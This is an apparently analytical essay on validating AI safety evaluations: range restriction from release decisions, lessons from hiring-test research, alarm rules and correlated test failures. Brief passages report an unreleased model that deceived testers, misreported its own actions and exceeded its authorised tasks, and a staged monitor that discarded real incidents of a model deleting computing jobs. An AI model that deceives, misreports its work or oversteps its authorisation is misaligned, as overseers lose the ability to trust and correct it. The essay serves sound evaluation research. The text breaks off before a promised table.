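The usual way to check a composite without waiting for new data is cross-validation: leaving out some models, fitting the weights to the rest and predicting the ones left out. This works badly if the omitted models are closely related to any of the rest. A regression can predict a mid-cycle update quite well just by fitting traits it shares with the same developer's previous and next versions, but would then fail on other developers' models.

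Including models from the same family also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of models. Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and family accounts for 70% of the variation in both the test and the outcome. For estimating the correlation between the two, the 20 models provide about as much information as eight unrelated ones. This is roughly why the correlation between two agent-safety tests changed from positive to negative when Wang and colleagues left out a single developer.

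Which models to hold out depends on the forecast. A regulator that expects models from new developers should hold out whole model families, one at a time. A developer forecasting its own next release can learn from its earlier models, so it should fit the weights to older releases and test them on later ones. Lin and Lin held out whole families of related benchmarks, which was right for their question, but their result doesn't show how well the weights would work on an unfamiliar family of models.

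### 160 benchmarks and four models

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, had an extreme case of many tests and few models. They compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 scores based on human ratings, but for only four models, all chat versions of Llama 2 in different sizes. For the human ratings, more than 2,000 paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 in over 13,000 conversations.

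With four models, a correlation between unrelated, normally distributed scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. About 10% of such correlations would be above 0.9 or below −0.9, which is 880 of the 8,800 pairs in this study. The models also differ mainly in size, so any two scores that improve with size will correlate strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all the correlations, but four models can produce at most three.

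The researchers also predicted the human ratings from all the benchmarks at once. They fitted a regression to three of the models and used it to predict the fourth model's ratings, and the predictions were mostly close. Leaving a model out was a useful safeguard because countless sets of 160 weights would fit three models exactly. But the fourth model always came from the same family as the other three, so a regression that had captured only the effect of model size could have predicted its ratings well. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the result and draw no strong conclusions about individual benchmarks.

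Models that scored better on most of the benchmarks tended to do worse on the ratings of safety, harmfulness and dishonesty. More capable models may be easier to lead into harmful answers, or the safety ratings may not have been very good, as the paper notes. Either way, an equally weighted average of these benchmarks would have ranked the four models in almost the reverse order of their safety ratings.

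### False claims of incremental validity

Besides the random error from small samples, noisy measurement can also produce false findings, and more data makes this problem worse. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate it with ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for temperature removes the link between them. But when they simulated 120 days in which the analyst had only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, a statistically significant link remained in 92% of 10,000 runs. The ratings captured only part of the effect of temperature, and ice cream sales picked up some of the rest. In the same way, a new AI evaluation can pick up what a noisy existing test of the same trait missed.

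This problem grows with sample size. With 30 observations and correlations of 0.6, Westfall and Yarkoni put the rate of false claims at 7% if both measures have a reliability of 0.8 and 12% if both have 0.4, compared with an intended rate of 5%. With 3,000 observations, the rates are 16% and 48%, even though the correlations are only 0.3. For a few dozen AI models, overfitting is therefore the bigger worry.

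Claims that two tests measure separate traits are more prone to error. Researchers often make them when both tests are statistically significant in the same regression. But even if both tests measure a single trait, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and each has a reliability of 0.8, both will be significant more than 65% of the time with 300 observations. Studies of open models are already approaching that sample size.

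The makers of a new benchmark might also argue that it is better than an old one because only the new one is statistically significant when both are included. This argument can be wrong more than half the time when the two are equally good. The right check is to test the difference between them directly.

Westfall and Yarkoni found, surprisingly, that errors were most common when reliability was moderate. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to an assumption that both measures are equally reliable. Without that assumption, a less reliable control always leaves a larger false association. The practical lesson is to make the existing tests as reliable as possible before judging what a new one adds, because noise in the existing tests makes any new test appear to add more than it does.

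### A real gain without a new trait

Suppose two tests measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.7, and the trait has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. Each test then has a validity of 0.5 × √0.7, or 0.42, and predicts 17.5% of the variation. The overlap between the tests is 0.7. By the formula for averaging similar tests, the two together predict

0.175 × 2/(1 + 0.7) = 0.206,

or 20.6%. The second test raises R² by about 3 percentage points, and the gain would appear in new models too. But it comes entirely from averaging out noise, and no number of further tests of this trait could raise R² above 25%.

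With about 210 independent models, a significance test would detect the 3-point gain 80% of the time, and a researcher might then mistakenly claim to have found a new dimension of AI risk. The developer could prevent this by rerunning the first test with fresh prompts and measuring how much the rerun improves the prediction. If a new test improves the prediction no more than the rerun does, there is no reason to think it measures anything the first test doesn't.

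Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the links between the underlying traits after allowing for measurement error. They tried this on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires that were supposed to share three traits. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of a trait seemed to predict many behaviours independently of each other, but the structural models found almost no such behaviours. When researchers can't estimate a test's reliability, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values.

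### When the grader can't decide

Even reliability is hard to estimate for AI evaluations, because rerunning a test can miss grading errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five sets of tests on 26 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. On most tests, a language model graded each answer as harmful (0), safe (1) or ambiguous (0.5). The researchers set each model to give its most likely answer, so a rerun would change very little and the tests would look highly reliable.

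They also compared two graders on 16 of the models. On HarmBench, one grader marked 55% of the answers ambiguous, and the two graders gave the same mark to 75%. They then tried counting the ambiguous answers as harmful, as safe or as something in between, and leaving them out. Depending on the choice, a model's rank varied by 7.44 places on average, although the answers were identical. On a set of short, plainly unsafe requests, only 6% of the answers were ambiguous and ranks varied by less than one place.

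Some of this ambiguity acts like noise, but much of it is systematic. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguity was more common in incoherent or off-topic answers and in models not trained to follow instructions. A composite that counts an ambiguous answer as half safe therefore partly measures whether a model writes clearly enough to be graded. On AirBench, one of the five sets of tests, larger models gave far fewer ambiguous answers, so the problem is probably smaller for frontier models. A developer should still report how many answers its grader couldn't classify.

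### A study of AI releases

Measuring incremental validity properly would take cooperation between developers. They could start by agreeing on a few outcomes, such as how often deployed models lie about tools or help with violent crime, and measuring each over the same period after every release. The outcomes should have a different grader from the tests, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

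Before each release, the developer would run an agreed set of tests twice, with different prompts, to estimate their reliability. It would then publish three forecasts. The baseline forecast would use the previous model's production rate, a measure of general capability and the existing tests. The second would add the new test to this baseline, and the third would instead add a rerun of an existing test. The developer would fix the weights beforehand, averaging similar tests into groups and weighting the groups equally unless it had enough data to justify other weights.

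The incremental validity of the new test would be how much the second forecast improves on the baseline for releases that came after the weights were fixed. Comparing the second forecast with the third would show whether the improvement came from more than averaging out noise. The results should also appear separately for each model family, in case one developer accounts for the whole gain.

The main obstacle is the small number of models. With an existing test of validity 0.5 and a new one of validity 0.4, a study would need about 35 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the new test's contribution if the tests don't overlap, 85 if their overlap is 0.3, and 375 if it is 0.6. It would need more if the models were related. A developer that releases four comparable models a year can't do this alone, and even a joint study could probably detect the contribution only of tests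 that are quite different from the existing ones.

Tracking several kinds of misbehaviour per model would help somewhat, but 20 outcomes for one model are not equivalent to 20 models. Developers should also keep the test results of models they decide not to release, since correlations calculated only from released models are distorted.

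## Why released models give a distorted picture

Researchers who compare test results with deployment outcomes usually have outcomes only for released models. Developers decide what to release partly from the test results, and they hold back or change the models that score worst. The data therefore lack the cases that would best show whether a bad score predicts misbehaviour. The scores of released models also cover a narrower range than the scores of all the models tested, which distorts the correlation between scores and outcomes, a problem psychologists call range restriction.

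A recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI shelved the release even though the model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

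The pre-deployment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra may have predicted very well how it would have behaved with the public, but production data can't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't released the model. OpenAI will probably change the model before any later release. A study of released models would include Astra's predecessor, which scored better, and leave out Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of its bad scores.

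### When the test decides the release

Range restriction is direct when developers decide which models to release using the same test that researchers are trying to validate. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.50 across all the models a developer trains, and the developer releases only those with the lowest risk scores. The table shows the validity the developer would find among the released models if scores and outcomes are normally distributed.

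| Models released | Standard deviation of scores (all models = 1) | Validity among released models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Safest 90% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Safest half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Safest fifth | 0.47 | 0.26 |

If the developer releases only the half of its models with the lower risk scores, R² falls from 25% to 11%, although the test is just as good. Each extra point of risk score still goes with the same average increase in misbehaviour, but the released models' scores vary less, so the scores account for less of the variation in outcomes. Applying the test more strictly narrows the range of scores further, which weakens the evidence from released models that the test works.

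The standard correction estimates the validity across all models from the validity *r* among the released ones:

corrected validity = r·U / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

*U* is the standard deviation of all tested models' scores divided by that of the released models' scores. For the safer half, *U* is 1/0.60, or about 1.66, and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.50.

The formula assumes that the developer knows *U* and that the test alone decided which models to release. It also assumes that the outcome rises with the score in a straight line, with equal scatter around that line at every score. Data from released models can't show whether these last two assumptions hold above the release threshold. If misbehaviour rises steeply just above the threshold, the corrected validity will be too low.

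The correction also doesn't make up for a small sample. With 20 released models and an observed validity of 0.33, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.67. After correction, it runs from −0.22 to 0.83.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by reporting a regression slope, such as the number of extra cases per 100,000 replies for each 10 points of score. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) note in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that direct range restriction distorts correlations but not slopes. Slope estimates do become less precise, and a developer that releases the safer half of its models needs about 2.75 times as many models to estimate the slope as precisely as from an unselected group.

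### Tests that played no part in the release

A developer may also want to validate a new test by running it on models it has already released. The developer selected those models using older tests that overlap with the new one. This is indirect range restriction, and it usually distorts the results less than selecting models on the new test itself would.

The difference can make a new test look better than an old one. Suppose both have a validity of 0.50 across all models, with an overlap of 0.50, and the developer released only the half of its models that scored as safer on the old test. Among the released models, the old test has a validity of 0.33 and the new one 0.41. Adding the new test to the old one seems to raise R² from 11% to 21%, but across all models the increase is from 25% to 33%. Adding the old test to the new one seems to raise R² by only 4 percentage points, about half the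 increase across all models. The developer might well drop the old test, though the two are equally good.

Hiring studies show a similar pattern. *A reply to commentaries*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, cites a 1984 review of cognitive ability tests by Schmitt and others. The average validity was 0.34 in studies of people already in their jobs and 0.30 in studies that followed people over time without using the test to hire them. It was 0.26 where employers had used the test to hire. The studies may have differed in other ways, but range restriction would produce this order.

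It is harder to determine how much indirect restriction matters. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much selecting on one measure reduces the spread of scores on another. If the two correlate at 0.50 and an employer hires half the applicants, the standard deviation on the second measure falls by only 8%. They concluded that corrections for indirect restriction should generally be below 10%.

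However, the spread of scores can understate how much selection has lowered a test's validity if the basis for selection itself predicts the outcome. In the example of the old and new tests, the standard deviation on the new test also falls by 8%, but its validity has to rise by 23%, from 0.41 back to 0.50. The formula for direct restriction would raise it only to 0.44. An accurate correction would also need the old test's correlations with the new test and with the outcome.

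### How release hides overlap

Looking only at released models also distorts how much two tests appear to overlap. Suppose a developer adds up each model's scores on two tests and releases the models with the lowest totals.

| Overlap among all models | Overlap if the safer half are released | Overlap if the safest fifth are released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
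| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

A model with a bad score on one test can get a total low enough for release only if it did well on the other. Among released models, bad scores on one test therefore tend to go with good scores on the other, even if the tests are unrelated. This makes tests with a substantial overlap of 0.50 look almost independent.

This makes redundant tests look complementary. If two tests correlate at 0.50 and each has a validity of 0.40, adding the second raises R² from 16% to 21% across all models, an increase of a third. Among the safer half, it seems to raise R² from 4.7% to 9.0%. That gain is slightly smaller in percentage points, but a developer that looked only at released models would conclude that the second test was nearly as informative as the first and barely overlapped with it.

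The size of the distortion depends on the release rule. If the developer instead requires a score in the safer half on each test separately, unrelated tests stay unrelated, and an overlap of 0.50 falls to 0.27. Many AI developers set a separate threshold for each evaluation, and Mendoza and Le warn that the usual corrections don't directly apply when candidates must pass several hurdles.

The more tests a total includes, the less each one influences the decision. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if tests correlate with each other at 0.25 on average, each correlates with the total at 0.79 when there are two tests and at 0.66 when there are four. Selecting on a total of many tests may therefore restrict the range of scores on any one test only modestly.

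A developer can calculate the overlap from the scores of every model it tested, released or not, so it doesn't need to apply a correction.

### Safeguards that respond to scores

A test can also look useless because the developer acted on its result. Mint reports that OpenAI rated its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, as "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could find new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without human help. If a developer responds to such a result by blocking requests for cyberattacks, the model may cause few attacks after release even if the test was right.

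Suppose a test would have a validity of 0.50 if the developer added no safeguards, but the developer adds stronger safeguards to models with higher scores. If the added safeguards reduce harm by a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of score, the test's observed validity falls to 0.28. If they reduce harm by half a standard deviation, validity falls to zero. If they reduce it by three-quarters, validity is −0.28, and the models that looked most dangerous before release tend to cause the least harm.

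Correcting for range restriction doesn't help here, because the developer may have released every model, in which case the range of scores isn't restricted. The developer needs to record which safeguards each model had, and either compare models with the same safeguards or measure what the models tried to do before a filter stopped them. For a cyber test, the number of blocked attempts may be a better outcome measure than the number of successful attacks.

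Retraining creates a related problem. When a model fails a test, a developer may train it further and test it again until it passes. The final score is the right one to compare with the outcome, because it comes from the model that was released. But if the extra training targeted the test's questions, the score may improve much more than the behaviour. A developer that also keeps the earlier scores can check whether models that needed several attempts misbehave more after release than models that passed the first time.

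### Panels that are too wide

Studies of public models often have the opposite problem, too much variation in scores. The factor analysis of eight safety benchmarks, for example, covers models from tiny to frontier, so its scores vary far more than those of the few models a frontier developer might release. Including very weak models can make almost any two tests related to capability look closely correlated.

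The formula for direct restriction shows how large this effect can be. If a test has a validity of 0.30 among frontier models, its validity will be 0.69 in a panel with three times the spread of scores, provided the same straight-line relationship holds. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench overlap at 0.89 in the panel, which would correspond to an overlap of only about 0.55 among models with a third of the panel's spread on one of the tests.

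A developer should therefore take all the correlations for a forecast from the same kind of models. Suppose two tests each have a validity of 0.50 and overlap at 0.50 among the models that matter. The second test then adds about 8 percentage points to R². If the developer instead combined validities of 0.33 from its released models with an overlap of 0.80 from a wide public panel, it would calculate a gain of only 1 point.

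### The dispute over hiring tests

For decades, psychologists relied on validities from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Meta-analysts routinely corrected these validities for range restriction, but Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that many of the corrections were far too large. The table compares some of their estimates with those that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998.

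| Predictor of job performance | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data, but the main criticism was that researchers took an average *U*, calculated mostly from studies of job applicants, and applied it to all the studies. They could usually calculate *U* only for applicant studies, because only those had scores for the people who weren't hired. About 80% of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, whom employers had hired on some other basis, so the restriction in those studies was only indirect.

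A meta-analysis of European studies by Salgado and others illustrates the size of the effect. Its estimates of *U*, which covered 20 of its 120 studies, averaged 1.61. Correcting for the effect and for errors in ratings of job performance raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62. However, 78% of the studies were of current employees, and some of the estimates of *U* were inferred from hiring rates.

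Inferring *U* from the share of applicants selected assumes that the test alone determined who was selected. Sackett and colleagues describe data from 174 colleges on the SAT, a test used in American college admissions. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a *U* of 1.54 if they had considered only the SAT. The actual *U* was 1.2. Correcting an observed validity of 0.33 gives 0.47 with the inferred *U* but 0.39 with the actual one.

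With the revised validities and a correlation of 0.38 between the two tests, adding a work sample to a test of mental ability would raise R² from about 10% to 15%. That is still an increase of about half, but it is a gain of 5 percentage points rather than the 14 that Schmidt and Hunter's figures implied.

The revised validities also change which tests seem indispensable. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues combined six common predictors. Leaving out mental ability lowered the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older validities, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the revised ones.

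The critics replied that restriction among current employees can be severe. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) argued that an employer's actual basis for hiring could plausibly correlate with a test at 0.90, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also thought Sackett and colleagues had used a correction method that understates the effect. Oh, Mendoza and Le added that a lack of information about restriction doesn't mean there was no restriction.

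Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, pointed out that employers select for ability even without an ability test, for example through interviews and educational requirements. AI developers may do something similar. If a team abandons weak or unruly versions of a model before formal testing, even a complete set of test scores covers only the versions it kept.

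Sackett and colleagues replied that they do favour correction when researchers know how much the spread has shrunk. They and their critics disagree mostly about what to assume when nobody knows. For the studies behind the 0.51, Hunter had estimated that the standard deviation of employees' scores was 0.67 of that of applicants. Sackett and colleagues had a new estimate of 0.86, based on a reanalysis of the original reports. With that estimate, the direct formula would raise Hunter's validity before this correction from 0.36 to about 0.41, instead of 0.51. This supports the claim that Hunter overcorrected, but it also suggests that 0.36 is too low for those studies.

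Newer studies of mental ability have found even lower validity. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average validity of 0.16. It rose to 0.22 after they corrected for errors in the performance ratings and, in the studies that followed people over time, for range restriction. The uncorrected figure matters here because it doesn't depend on *U*, so disputes about *U* can't explain why it is low. Jobs or the way employers rate performance may have changed, or restriction in the newer studies may be greater than the correction allows for.

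### Correcting AI results

AI developers use their evaluations to decide which models to release, so their case is closer to employers who hired on a test than to most studies in the dispute. Some correction is probably appropriate, but outsiders rarely know the spread of scores before selection because developers seldom publish results for models they held back.

Even the developer has to decide which models to include when calculating *U*. It may have tested dozens of versions from one training run, most of them nearly identical, and a few early versions it never considered releasing. Including the early versions could easily double *U*. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, traced some overcorrection in hiring research to using the spread of scores in the whole country instead of among recent local applicants. For a release decision,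 the relevant group is the models the developer might realistically have released.

When *U* is uncertain, a single corrected figure is misleading. An observed validity of 0.33 becomes 0.39 if *U* is 1.2, 0.50 if it is 1.66 and 0.60 if it is 2.14. A developer should publish the observed figure with the corrected figures for several plausible values of *U*, and explain how it chose those values. It should be especially wary of values that no data support. Sackett and colleagues criticise a meta-analysis of interviews that assumed employers had hired 5% of applicants in its studies of current employees, although its own studies of applicants implied that employers hired about half.

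Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction when there is no sound basis for one, which they call the principle of conservative estimation. This is sensible for a company selling a hiring test, because it prevents exaggerated claims. The principle is less clearly cautious for AI safety, because a developer that underestimates a test's validity may stop running a test that works.

### Outcomes for models that were held back

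Better data would help much more than a better formula. A developer with outcomes for 20 models from the safer half and five from the riskier half could estimate the slope between score and outcome about as precisely as it could with 53 models from the safer half alone. The five riskier models would also show whether the relationship stays linear beyond the release threshold, which no amount of data from released models can show.

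Staged releases are one way to get such outcomes. A developer could give a model with borderline scores to a small group of users, monitor it closely, and measure how often it misbehaves before deciding on a wider release. The group should do the same kinds of work as later users, or the developer won't be able to tell whether a difference in misbehavior comes from the users or the models.

Internal use can include models that the public never gets. According to Rai, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models released to users, so employees may sometimes use models that would not pass it. The developer could record how often those models exceed their instructions and compare this with their test scores. But employees use models differently from the public, and a developer may also restrict internal use of a worrying model. OpenAI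 paused tool use by its most capable models after an incident with another model in September 2026.

Deployment simulation could estimate production rates for unreleased models. For ordinary chat, a developer could simulate every candidate model and check the estimates against real rates for the models it releases. Simulated rates are predictions, so a test that correlates with them may not correlate as well with real outcomes. Simulated tools for agents can be unrealistic, so estimates for agents would need more checking before they could be used in place of real rates.

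For a new test, a developer can prevent direct restriction. In some of the American employment service's studies of its aptitude tests, staff tested applicants but didn't give employers the scores, so the scores could not affect hiring. An AI developer could likewise run an experimental evaluation before each release and keep the results from the release committee until after measuring the outcomes. This would be reckless for a test that might reveal a catastrophic danger, but reasonable for one that measures how often a model invents sources or asks for needless confirmation. Release decisions based on the established tests would still restrict the new one indirectly, but the developer would have the scores it needs to correct for that.

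## Alarm rules and the weight of several clean results

For a severe risk, a developer needs both a forecast and a decision on whether to hold the release. It could set a limit on a composite score, but then a good result on one test can offset an alarming one on another. Suppose higher scores mean more risk, and a model scores three standard deviations above average on a test of help with dangerous pathogens and one standard deviation below average on each of the tests for bias, privacy and sycophancy. With equal weights, its total is zero, the same as an average model's. Fitted weights change how much each score counts, but a good score can still offset a bad one.

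Letting a low score on one test offset a high score on another makes sense when both tests measure the same danger, because the difference is probably noise, but it makes much less sense when they measure different dangers. The table compares a limit on the total score with a separate limit on each test. Both rules hold back 10% of safe models. Used alone with a limit that holds back 10% of safe models, each test would catch 80% of the models that have the danger it measures. The scores are normally distributed with independent noise.

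| Share of dangerous models caught | Danger raises both of two scores | Danger raises one of two | Danger raises one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total | 96% | 59% | 27% |
| Limit on each test | 90% | 70% | 48% |

A limit on the total score is better than separate limits at catching a danger that raises both scores. If the danger raises only one, separate limits catch more, because the other score adds only noise to the total.

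### Any test, every test, or one after another

An alarm rule turns several pass-or-fail results into one verdict. Suppose a developer has two tests that each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Of 2,000 candidate models, 100 are dangerous. (No developer has that many candidates, but the number avoids fractions.)

| Rule | Dangerous models released, independent misses | Dangerous models released, misses correlated at 0.5 | Safe models held |
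|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 20 | 20 | 190 |
| Hold if any test fails | 4 | 12 | 361 |
| Hold only if both fail | 36 | 28 | 19 |

If the two tests' errors are independent, holding a model that fails either test catches 96% of dangerous models and flags 19% of safe ones. Holding only models that fail both catches 64% and flags 1%. Alarms are more reliable under the second rule, since 77% of the models it holds are dangerous, compared with 21% under the first, but it releases nine times as many dangerous models.

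If the misses correlate at 0.5, both tests miss a dangerous model in 12% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with 4% if the misses are independent. The any-fails rule then catches 88% of dangerous models. Compared with using one test, it holds 171 more safe models to stop 8 more dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 21 times as bad as holding a safe one. With independent misses, the threshold is about 11 times.

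The developer could also catch more dangerous models by making the first test stricter. If scores are normally distributed, a limit that flags 19% of safe models would catch 89% of dangerous ones, so adding a second test with correlated misses would be no improvement. The second test looks slightly better if false alarms also correlate at 0.5, because the any-fails rule would then flag only 14.5% of safe models, and a single test with that false-alarm rate would catch 86% of dangerous ones.

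False alarms also accumulate. With ten tests that each flag 10% of safe models independently, the any-fails rule would hold 65% of safe models. A release committee that faces so many alarms will probably start explaining them away. One compromise is to hold a model if it fails at least two of three tests. If all errors are independent, this rule catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 3% of safe ones.

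A developer may apply the weakest rule without meaning to. If it reruns a failed test and releases the model once the model passes, it is in effect holding the model back only if every run fails.

In staged testing, the results of one test decide whether a model takes the next. Staging by itself reduces the number of tests without changing the errors. If only models that fail the first test take the second, the verdicts are the same as under a rule that holds a model only if it fails both, but only 270 of the 2,000 models need the second test. If only models that pass the first test take the second, the verdicts are the same as under the any-fails rule, and 1,730 models need the second test.

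A second stage is more useful when it is a better test that is too expensive to run on every model. Suppose the developer makes the first test strict enough to catch 95% of dangerous models, which means it also flags 32% of safe ones. The developer then investigates each flagged model in depth, confirming 95% of the dangerous ones and clearing 90% of the safe ones. Together, the two stages catch 90% of dangerous models and hold back only 3% of safe ones, and about 700 models need investigating.

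Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models with a staged alarm, described in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Language models first flag suspicious activity, a second stage discards 95% of those flags, and researchers read summaries of the most worrying cases. When Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's activity, the second stage passed on four. The second stage also discarded two real incidents in which a model had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because it focuses on more serious risks. Later stages cannot recover what an earlier one discards, so a developer has to measure the detection rate of the whole sequence.

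### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular model is dangerous, and the model passes the first test. A dangerous model would pass 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dangerous is now

0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 1.2%.

If the model also passes the second test and misses are independent, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.26%. If misses correlate at 0.5 and false alarms are still independent, the chance falls only to 0.77%. At that correlation, the second test misses 60% of the dangerous models that the first test missed, compared with 20% of all dangerous models, so the developer should use the 60% figure once the model has passed the first test.

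These figures depend heavily on the developer's initial estimate of the chance of danger. If that estimate is 20%, two clean results with correlated misses leave a 3.6% chance of danger. Tests can't provide the initial estimate, so developers who disagree about it can draw quite different conclusions from the same clean results.

Assuming that tests fail independently is more dangerous when the list of clean results is long. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example of ten AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together, which is no better than using one technique. The paper also compares seven techniques on theoretical grounds and tentatively concludes that they share many failure modes. It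 excludes safety evaluations, so its argument applies to them only by analogy.

### Why different checks miss the same faults

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written versions of a program, and engineers at first hoped the versions would fail independently. In experiments in the 1980s and early 1990s, the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why with a probabilistic model in which some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

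Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the idea to methods of finding faults. Let θA(i) be the probability that method A misses fault i, and θB(i) the same for method B. For any given fault, the two methods succeed or fail independently. Averaged over all faults, however,

P(both miss) = mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB.

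If a team uses the same method twice, the covariance becomes the variance of θA, which can't be negative. So repeating a method is never better than independence would imply, and it is worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. With two different methods, the covariance can be negative, because the faults that are hard for one may be easy for the other. The pair then does better than independence would imply.

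The same reasoning can explain the correlation of 0.5 in the example of the two AI tests. Suppose a third of dangerous models are hard to detect, and each test misses these 60% of the time but never misses the rest. Each test then misses 20% of dangerous models overall, and both tests miss the same model 12% of the time, although their errors on any particular model are independent.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment on railway signalling. Computer science students learned either to check code by reading it or to test how a program behaved. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers each examined two simulated programs. Both programs had eight planted faults based on real ones. The researchers used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate the expected number of faults that two people would both miss.

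| Faults expected to remain | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In Program 2, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers missed another. A mixed pair of one tester and one checker therefore did better than it would have if their misses were independent. In Program 1, the two methods' misses were slightly positively correlated, but a mixed pair still did better than two people using the same method. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other software. The students worked alone, so the figures for pairs come from the model.

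Littlewood and colleagues proved that if using one method twice works as well as using another method twice, using each once works better. They also warned that, even with a negative correlation between the methods, using one method twice can still be the best choice if it is much stronger than the other.

Reporting a single detection rate for a whole category can make repeated tests look more effective than they are. When the researchers pooled the two programs, they estimated that two checkers would miss 24.4% of faults. When they sorted the faults into two classes and used only the average miss rate for each class, the estimate fell to 20.7%, because averaging removed the differences in miss rate between faults in the same class. An AI developer that knows only its average detection rate for "deception" would likewise overestimate what it gains by running a similar deception test again.

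### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Littlewood and Wright (2007) consider how confident an assessor should be when no faults appear, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The claim in their example is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One line of evidence is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a formal verification that the system meets its specification.

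Each line can rest on a faulty assumption. The "oracle" that judges whether the system passed a test may be wrong, and so may the specification. These errors are connected, since someone who misunderstood what the system should do could easily get both wrong. Littlewood and Wright assume, pessimistically, that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a faulty specification. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the assessor's remaining doubt, which is the probability that the claim is false.

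In one example, the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that both assumptions are wrong, a 10% chance that only the first is wrong, and a 10% chance that only the second is wrong. The assessor's doubt is 0.12 after verification alone, 0.074 after testing alone and 0.062 after both, so verification adds little beyond testing.

In another, much more encouraging example, either line alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and both together leave 0.045, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. The combined doubt is still about three times the 0.014 that an assessor would get by multiplying the two doubts.

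This second result also depends on a favourable assumption. The paper describes the correctness of the oracle and the specification as positively related, but its probabilities imply a negative relation, because they give a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 17.5% if the two were unrelated. Recalculating with the paper's formula gives a remaining doubt of about 0.07 if they are unrelated, and 0.09 if they are positively related to the degree stated. In the latter case, the second line of evidence would reduce the doubt by about a quarter.

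An additional clean result can even lower confidence. With one set of starting beliefs, Littlewood and Wright find that the assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 0.9996 after successful tests to 0.967 when verification also succeeds. Verification raises confidence when it is the only evidence. But a faulty specification lets every system pass, so a pass is also evidence that the specification is faulty, which gives the assessor reason to doubt the oracle that judged the tests. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs behind this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. Their analysis covers only the acceptance of bad systems, not the rejection of good ones.

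The same effect can appear in the two AI tests under simpler assumptions. Suppose one in nine dangerous models passes every test of this kind, and each test independently misses 10% of the others. Each test still misses 20% of dangerous models, and both miss 12%. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous after several clean results, starting from a 5% chance.

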